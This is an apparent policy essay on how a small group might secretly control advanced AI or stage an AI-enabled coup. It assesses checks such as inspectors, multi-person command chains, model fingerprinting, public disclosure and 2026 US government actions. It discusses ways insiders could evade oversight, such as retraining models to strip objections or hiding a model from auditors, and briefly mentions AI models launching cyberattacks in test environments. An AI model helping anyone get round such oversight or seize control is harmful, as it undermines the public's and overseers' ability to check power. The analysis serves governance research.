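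All of this requires AI far beyond today's, and some routes to a coup also require armies and governments to have adopted it widely. Keeping control of a small-group project requires much less, because the insiders only have to replace the researchers who might object, not soldiers or tax collectors. The checks inside the project could therefore weaken well before anyone was able to stage a coup, because the insiders would no longer need those researchers' cooperation.

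### Do fewer staff mean fewer objectors?

A smaller project has fewer people who might talk, but each of them knows more than most Manhattan Project workers did, so is easier to believe. The table uses invented numbers, with a 2 per cent chance that each ordinary employee tells an outsider and a 0.5 per cent chance for each person the leaders picked for loyalty.

| Invented project | Chance that at least one person with useful knowledge talks |
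|---|---|
| 500 ordinary staff, all of whom know enough | Over 99.9% |
| 500 ordinary staff, 40 of whom know enough | 55% |
| 30 ordinary staff, all of whom know enough | 45% |
| 30 people picked for loyalty, all of whom know enough | 14% |
| 10 people picked for loyalty, all of whom know enough | 5% |

If only 40 of the 500 staff know enough to be believed, cutting the staff to 30 lowers the chance of a useful leak only from 55 to 45 per cent. Choosing those 30 for their loyalty lowers it much further. Automation matters partly because a company that needs 30 top researchers, rather than hundreds, doesn't have to keep any who disagree with it.

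Staff can also protect the insiders. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees used their power against the only body entitled to remove him. If AI had been doing their work, the board could have ignored the threat. A chief executive who replaces his researchers with AI therefore loses possible defenders as well as possible objectors, although he won't need defenders if the AI itself takes his side.

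AI systems might object too. Forethought recommends training them to obey the law, to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties, and to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. If the AI systems doing the project's research all refused to continue, they could stop the work more effectively than a few worried engineers could. But copies of one model aren't independent of each other, as people are. Whoever controls the training could remove the objections from every copy at once, and AI companies already make versions for their own employees that have few safeguards. So this check works only if the insiders can't retrain the system on their own.

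### Inspectors and auditors

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes that a government project have its own inspector general and that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, also examine it.

An inspector general working inside the project could read its records and question its staff while there was still time to act. But the president can legally dismiss inspectors general if he gives Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing so. A judge ruled eight months later that he had broken the law, but did not give them their jobs back. A president could therefore remove the project's inspector general in a day, though he would risk drawing attention to the project because members of Congress would want to know why.

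The president can't dismiss the head of the GAO, who serves for 15 years and can be removed only by an act of Congress or impeachment. He can withhold documents, though, so the GAO's auditors might learn very little. The GAO can normally sue an agency that refuses to hand over records, but not if the president has designated the activities they concern as foreign intelligence or counter-intelligence. Even when it can sue, it may lose, as it did in 2002 when a judge threw out its case against Vice-President Dick Cheney over the records of an energy task force. The auditors would also have trouble with version B, where a company pays for its own research and there may be no government spending to audit.

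### A chain of command that needs more than one person

Gladstone AI, a company that wrote a report on AI risk for the State Department in 2024, has proposed a chain of command in which no one person can act alone. American nuclear missile crews work this way. An AI project could require several people to enter codes before anyone retrained the main system or removed its safeguards.

In Forethought's report, Davidson and his co-authors also suggest dividing the stages of AI development between different human teams, even after AI could do all the work. To make secret tampering easier to detect, developers would take a digital fingerprint of each model after training, store copies in several safe places and regularly check the model against the fingerprint. Several officials would have to approve orders to large groups of military AI systems, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

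These rules would be a real obstacle to a project director who wanted to seize control. A president could get round them more easily, because he could keep replacing officials who refused until one agreed, as Nixon did in 1973. The codes would bind him only if people he couldn't dismiss, such as judges or members of Congress, held some of them. He would probably argue that this arrangement unlawfully took away his powers as commander-in-chief, and a court might agree.

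### Access for several institutions

The coups report also recommends that no single institution should have the strongest AI to itself. Under its proposal, access would depend on how dangerous each ability is. Help with strategy would be widely available, including to all the political parties, while people who secure critical systems would get hacking abilities first. Employees and outside auditors could use the AI's research abilities to look for hidden loyalties. Military abilities would stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing them.

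For the same reason, Davidson and his co-authors want several developers to survive, because one company's systems can check another's. They acknowledge that a single project might be more secure and less rushed, and would accept one if other risks made it necessary. Even then, they would want several organisations to sell access to the project's systems, and congressional committees, courts and preferably allied countries to oversee the project.

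They argue that a leader can't easily reverse this sharing once it is established, because the institutions that would lose access have reason to resist. That seems right for a court or a parliament that already has a system running on its own computers. But that system becomes less useful as soon as the insiders finish a better one. If progress were as fast as in *AI 2027*, a president could leave every existing system in place and withhold only the newest models for a few months.

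The coups report also relies on contracts as a check, because a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that the government can drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes. Such contracts restrain a president only if every good supplier insists on similar limits, and the appeals court's ruling in September gave suppliers a reason not to insist on them.

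Davidson and his co-authors accept that a determined leader could remove many of their safeguards, but they think the safeguards would still prevent many attempts, because most people who might seize power would do so only if they had an easy chance. This is plausible for an executive who ends up with sole control of a powerful system without planning to, but less reassuring for a president who has already decided he wants that control.

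### Telling the public

Kokotajlo would rely more on public knowledge than on officials. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* recommends that chief executives publicly promise not to build AGI in secret, and that companies or governments adopt reporting rules to make the promise hard to break.

Once its AI reached certain benchmark scores, a company would publish the best results of its internal systems on every important capability. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to all the models it was still using internally. It would also publish, and keep up to date, a safety case, which is its argument that it wasn't endangering the public. Employees could criticise the safety case online without asking permission.

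Kokotajlo expects this to put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the company's claims. The same few people would still make the decisions, but they would hear from many more critics, and the public would know more about what they were doing. Rivals and hostile governments would learn some things sooner. He thinks people exaggerate that drawback, because China's government will probably find out most of those things by spying, and publishing test scores doesn't give away the model.

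A president who wanted secrecy could ask the company to stop publishing. In version B its leaders would probably agree, and a classified contract would give them a legal reason. If they refused, he would have a harder time, since he generally can't classify a company's own research. Either way, he couldn't end the arrangement quietly, because thousands of researchers would lose access on the same day and many would tell reporters.

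That alarm works only if the company has listed all its models. Insiders could give researchers access to nine models and hide a tenth, and nobody outside would notice. To detect this, someone would have to compare the published list with what the data centres were running. The embedded outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could do this if the companies let them see the computing records.

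## How government involvement is developing

Between June and December 2026 the US government asked to test AI companies' newest models, chose some of their customers, rewrote its terms for buying from them and discussed owning part of them. None of this necessarily makes a small-group project harder to run. Some kinds of involvement let many more people learn what the newest AI can do, while others only add a few powerful officials to the group that already knows.

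### Six forms of involvement

| Form, from weak to strong | Who learns more | Who decides | US events, June to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing and audits | A few testers, auditors and directors | Company leaders | Order of 2 June; accord of 29 September; promises of embedded evaluators |
| Control over access | Officials, and the customers they approve | Officials on customers; company leaders on the rest | Fable 5 directive; approved customers for new models |
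| Defence contracts | Military users and officials with clearances | The military on its own use; company leaders on training | Directive of 5 June |
| Part-ownership | Perhaps a government director or two | Depends on the rights attached to the shares | Talks reported in June |
| Soft nationalisation | Officials who direct the company | Officials, on the most important questions | Some elements only |
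| Single national project | People on a named list | The project's director and the president | None made public |

A government doesn't have to go through these forms in order. Between 2 and 12 June 2026, the US government used or discussed four of the six. A single form can also widen one kind of access while narrowing another. For example, a defence contract might let thousands of soldiers use a model but allow only engineers with security clearances to work on the military version.

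### Testing and audits

Government testers may find dangers that a company would miss. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the government has resources no company can copy, including classified intelligence, secure computers, and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence.

The order of 2 June set up voluntary reviews of models with strong hacking abilities. According to the text in the Federal Register, it lets a developer ask officials about a model still "under development", so a review could begin well before release. But the government's classified tests measure only hacking. Although a system that could replace a company's researchers would probably be good at hacking too, the testers would be looking for threats to computer networks, not for signs that the company no longer needed its staff. They would also have to follow confidentiality rules.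 The reviews therefore mean that a few people in the executive branch also know about a model, but the company still makes the decisions.

Trump had planned to sign a stronger version on 21 May, with a review window of 90 days instead of 30. According to *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026), he cancelled the signing hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called him to argue that the long wait would slow American companies in their competition with China. This fits Kokotajlo's expectation that company leaders will take their case straight to the president. They succeeded even though the reviews would have been voluntary.

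The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. The largest AI companies met officials at the White House on 4 August, but the government did not publish its rulebook, which made smaller developers unhappy (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). If the rules are private, most members of Congress can't read them, and an engineer who suspects her employer of breaking them can't check what they require.

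The accord of 29 September relies on the companies to check themselves. It created no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The promised internal teams and outside auditors are to check how each company monitors its own models. As worded in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026), the monitoring covers "training and deployment", so it should include unreleased models.

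That makes the accord broader than the June order in one respect. But the government appoints no auditor and sets no common test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditors report to an independent committee of each company's board, not to the government, so a few company directors are the people most likely to learn something new. They could matter in version A, where executives hide the project from the whole government, because a board can dismiss a chief executive without waiting for a law. How much they learn depends on what the executives let the auditor see. The signers also conceded that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

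The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would be harder to deceive than an auditor who visits to check whether the controls work. An evaluator with what Anthropic's chief executive calls "employee-like access" might notice that a research team had stopped coming to meetings or that a large share of the computers was running something nobody discussed. However, the companies promised this access voluntarily and can legally withdraw it, although outsiders would probably notice and ask why.

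### Control over who gets access

When officials decide who may use a model, more outsiders usually see it than if it had stayed inside the company. This happened with Mythos 5 after the Fable 5 directive. Under the June order, the government and the developer are supposed to jointly choose which "trusted partners" get early access.

The danger is that the list gets shorter with each new model. Company leaders and officials can both cut it on security grounds, and each can cite the other's caution as a reason. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, sees a trend of this kind. In *Locked Down*, an essay from early August, Leicht says that the government often partly reverses its restrictions but usually leaves some in place. Controlling which customers get access also does not limit a system that is never offered to customers.

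### Defence contracts and the June directive

Three days after the order on testing, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should use AI. It directs them to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". Many more officials will therefore know from experience what good AI can do, which should help with the agencies' lack of expertise.

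The directive alone won't show officials what AI systems the companies have yet to release. It calls for faster purchasing so that national security staff can use the same AI as the public, but that would still leave them behind the companies' own researchers. The directive also requires the intelligence director to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI. It contains no similar instruction for unreleased American systems, and such an instruction would be legally difficult anyway.

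Several parts of the directive would help protect a small-group project from outsiders. The Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' AI from theft. These partnerships might include sharing intelligence about threats, helping to vet staff and securing data centres. Some security officers would then know a company's buildings and personnel in detail. But their job would be to protect the company's secrets, and vetting can remove difficult employees as well as spies.

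Other parts of the directive move decisions about how AI is used from companies to the government. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Officials had raised this concern about Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute. Agency heads must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the directive's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year, but must report each exception to two of the president's advisers. In *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring says it expects the policies to become contract requirements.

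A company that accepts these terms can no longer veto how soldiers use a model it has delivered, but it still decides what to train next. If the company's leaders and the president later wanted to misuse AI together, the terms would have removed one chance for someone at a supplier to refuse.

The directive also prepares for the government to run more AI itself. Agencies may develop their own systems where commercial ones are unsuitable, and officials had 90 days to plan secure computing facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". Version C, a formal programme known only to people on a list, would need such facilities, but ordinary military AI would too, so the plan isn't a sign that anyone intends to build superintelligence there. A classified annex was due by 3 September.

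### Government shareholdings

On the day he signed the directive, Trump told reporters that his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake. Buntz adds that senior officials had reportedly held preliminary talks with companies about the government buying shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares. When reporters asked about the resemblance between his idea and Sanders's, Trump said that his voters' economic views and Sanders's "aren't that far apart".

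How much control a government stake in a company gives depends on the rights attached to it. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, with no board seat and a promise to vote with the board on most matters. The same year it received a single "golden share" in US Steel that gives the president a veto over certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A golden share with a veto over training runs would let the government block an AI project, while a stake like the one in Intel would bring dividends but not that power.

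A shareholding also gives the government reasons to let a company's projects continue. If the Treasury owns billions of dollars of shares, officials who stop the company's most promising project lose public money, and the president may have told voters that they are part-owners. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that foreigners would distrust an American AI company partly owned by the US government. If so, the company would have fewer foreign customers and could depend more on Washington.

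### How close the government is to soft nationalisation

Soft nationalisation would require that officials can overrule a company's leaders on training, access and use. By December 2026 the government had overruled companies on access and was trying to use its contracts to do the same on military use. It had not publicly ordered any American company to stop training a model. The companies had slowed some training themselves. Anthropic, for example, delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

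The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, could move the government closer to control or leave it roughly where it is. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the force had adopted its charter. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that it did so at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started the 120-day period for its report. The report would therefore be due in mid-February 2027. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, but the force did commission a study from the president's science advisers, partly on "model control and accountability".

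Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth sit on the force, which Jay Clayton chairs. According to Hindustan Times, its report is to cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the harm that excessive regulation might do. The force is considering requiring companies to report breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards, but the requirement would not necessarily cover an AI that has learned to do a company's research. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

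Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who called Anthropic a "hostile party" in March, is to build the force's system for receiving early warnings from the companies. Anthropic's staff may hesitate to tell him frankly about their mistakes.

The task force brings information about all the leading developers to a small number of officials. This helps in version A, because someone comparing reports from several companies might notice that one had stopped discussing its research. In version B, where a few White House officials share the secret, the insiders know exactly whom to persuade. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. The president created it in a social media post and can abolish it the same way.

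Clayton told an interviewer in October that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk. He has pointed to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which he used to run, and the Federal Reserve as models. The SEC relies heavily on companies' own disclosures and punishes those that mislead investors, while the Federal Reserve keeps teams of examiners on the largest banks all year round, can demand their records, and can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. A system based only on disclosure would depend on reports written by the insiders themselves. If an agency had its own examiners at AI companies, with authority over internal models, it would have a much better chance of finding a secret project and stopping it.

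Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department task force of 5 November is meant to keep "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating AI (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). That description might cover an executive who lied to investors about a hidden model, but probably not one who had told the president everything.

### A single national project

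In a national project, the government gathers the best researchers and most of the computing power in one organisation. More officials learn about the work than before. But the rival companies, which had their own experts and good reason to watch each other, disappear or become suppliers. Far fewer people decide how to use the country's most advanced AI.

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone if built soon, analysed this path in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They compare four possible futures. One is a national project in which the US government races to build superintelligence and uses its lead to control AI development everywhere. In the other three, governments regulate private developers lightly, states hold each other back by threatening sabotage, or countries jointly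 build the means to halt dangerous AI development and then use them.

Barnett and Scher think that for a national project to end well, the United States would have to solve several hard problems at about the same time. It would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep the AI from spreading to terrorists, and avoid provoking a war. It would also have to make an AI far beyond human ability do what its makers want, and stop the people in charge from abusing their power. They conclude that the attempt would be far too dangerous and prefer a coordinated halt. They also don't expect light regulation to last, because they think governments will become more involved as AI grows more important to their security.

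Their work suggests that someone can expect the state to take charge and still worry about a small group. A national project might beat China and keep its secrets perfectly, then fail because nobody could restrain its leaders. The halt they prefer would require officials to know where the advanced chips are and be able to shut them down. The government could use the same means to stop a secret project at an American company, and would have them in place before it knew the project existed. But a president who wanted to protect one project could also use these controls to shut down its competitors.

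### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November (Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). From 3 January 2027 they will control the committees, which can call hearings and issue subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) without the president's agreement. This is probably the largest change of 2026 for version B, because the president's opponents will be able to demand a company's records.

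House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Had OpenAI followed such a rule in Australia, officials there would have heard about the Medicare breach by 14 August instead of 10 September. However, the leaders only requested these reports, and an incident report doesn't necessarily describe what a developer's internal systems can do.

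Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, keep a list of investigations that lawmakers have promised, with categories including AI companies, chips, and ties between the White House and the industry. On 23 November Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker of the House, promised an inquiry into Nvidia and the Commerce Department after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as its chief executive. He accused the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, of "corrupt abuse of power". Such an inquiry could accidentally reveal a secret AI project, since the project would need a great many chips.

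Subpoenas work slowly against someone who refuses. If Congress votes to hold that person in contempt, the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also sue, but when the House subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel in April 2019, he did not testify until June 2021. Companies usually cooperate sooner than presidential aides do, because a public fight worries investors and customers, but that might not matter to leaders who expected to have superintelligence within months.

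The elections also give more power to the members of Congress who are told about a secret government programme. The president already had to tell two leaders of the opposing party about a programme outside the ordinary oversight rules, and from January those two will control what the House and Senate vote on. Their party will also chair the intelligence and defence committees. A chair who thinks a briefing was misleading can call witnesses and hold up a spending bill, which a senior member of the minority generally can't do.

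New laws are less likely than investigations. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Some Republicans do want stricter rules. In an exit poll quoted in MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 65 per cent of Democratic voters and 39 per cent of Republican voters. This suggests that narrower bills might pass, as might conditions attached to a defence budget that Trump wants to sign.

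### Proposals to regulate internal use

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would apply before a model's release. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) outlines the proposal. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, the government could block unsafe ones, and evaluators would work inside the companies. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

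That waiting period would slow a small-group project. Suppose, for illustration, that a company needs three new generations of AI to get from automated research to superintelligence. The waits alone would add six to nine months. In *AI 2027* the same stretch takes four months, so adding the waits would give outsiders more than twice as long to find the project and act. But the waits would apply only if the company disclosed each new model or an evaluator found out about it. Representative Greg Casar called for a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, and he and Sanders have a bill for it.

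California's proposals come closest to a power to block a project. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that the state should be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that companies would also need independent testing at every stage from training onwards. The president can't dismiss the state officials who would use these powers. According to the National Law Review analysis, the new Congress is also unlikely to override state AI laws.

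The recommendations aren't law, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature would have to take them up. A state shutdown order would also face a legal fight if the project had a federal contract, and a company could move its computing to Texas. Still, if California adopted the plan, it would be the first American government with a power aimed at what an AI can do inside the company that develops it.

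### Competing forecasts

Leicht is confident that the US government will take control of frontier AI, and thinks the important question is which parts of the government will do so. He argues that states have absorbed one powerful technology after another to protect their monopoly on force. They failed with encryption because it was too easy to copy and spread. AI depends on huge data centres, nervous investors and the government's goodwill, so officials can take control of it. He also thinks their control could last, because a government with the best AI could use it to monitor the chip supply and hold back anyone trying to catch up.

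The process he describes starts without any law. Officials tell developers that they want to take part in security decisions, and developers agree, partly from fear of something worse and partly because their own products alarm them. A voluntary order, a private rulebook and a task force under the intelligence director fit this account well. The cancelled ceremony in May fits it badly, because if three phone calls could shorten even a voluntary review, some company leaders still had considerable power over the state.

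Leicht wants to divide control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside bodies. The Super Intelligence Force partly makes the first division, since the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office help lead it, but all its leaders work in the executive branch. The new Congress may do more to spread control, whether or not the White House wants it to.

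Even if Leicht is right about control, the state might not block a small group. He says the leading companies need the government's permission, and the government needs the companies for its military advantage and the stock market. A government in that position has reason to keep the few large developers going and to lock out foreigners, hobbyists and small competitors. It could end up controlling access to AI for nearly everyone except the people who make it.

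Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes both outright nationalisation and what he calls "soft" nationalisation, meaning government shareholdings or profit-sharing. He argues in an essay for the institute that competition is how people discover which ideas work, and that officials with a stake would have to choose which companies and technical methods to support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His argument is about innovation, but it also bears on secrecy, because strong developers can spot each other's unexplained progress and hire each other's unhappy staff, while a favoured national champion has no comparable rivals to do this. However, competing companies may each have reasons to hide their best systems, and general rules rarely apply inside the company.

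Spencer Ackerman has the opposite worry, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs and pointing out that almost nobody outside the companies can see what they are doing. He also attacks a draft bill from Anthropic, under which, he says, regulators would block the release of a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Nationalisation would take control from the oligarchs, but it wouldn't necessarily let the public see the work. The government owns its nuclear weapons laboratories, and outsiders know less about their work than about OpenAI's. Nationalisation would address Ackerman's complaint only if it came with the open oversight that the national security state usually resists.

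Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March 2026 that it might be better if the government built AGI, but that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". He had an interest in the answer, and one journalist thought he didn't want it to happen, at least not yet. Futurism also quotes Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir and expected nationalisation if AI companies took away office jobs while refusing to work with the military. By December the larger developers had made nationalisation less likely by cooperating, which supports Altman's guess and leaves their leaders in charge.

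### China and the United Kingdom

China's government is much closer to its developers. Companies with at least three Communist Party members must let them form a party organisation, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist the intelligence services. State bodies hold small stakes with special rights in some internet companies. The party has also acted quickly against a powerful businessman. In November 2020, days after Jack Ma criticised financial regulators, the regulators stopped the initial public offering of his company Ant Group, which would have been the largest ever.

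A Chinese company would therefore find it hard to run version A for long. The security services could ask for its records without first finding a crime, and no court would be likely to protect it, so the Chinese state is better placed than the American one to stop a project that hides from its leaders. But China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, cover services offered to the public and exempt systems that a company only develops or uses internally. The Chinese state is also worse placed to stop a secret project that its top leaders want, because they would meet less resistance than an American president would, with no opposition party chairing committees and no free press.

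The United Kingdom has skilled government testers but very little power over the companies they test. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, employs researchers who used to work at AI companies and examines many leading models before release. Leicht mentions that Anthropic's systems launched cyberattacks from inside the institute's test environments, which shows that the testers had strong models to work with. Developers give the institute access voluntarily, and most of them are American. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is in California.

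British officials might therefore recognise a dangerous system sooner than many of their American counterparts, if someone showed it to them. They could then warn Washington. If the White House already knew about the project and supported it, British officials would have to decide whether to tell anyone else and risk losing the American intelligence that Britain depends on.
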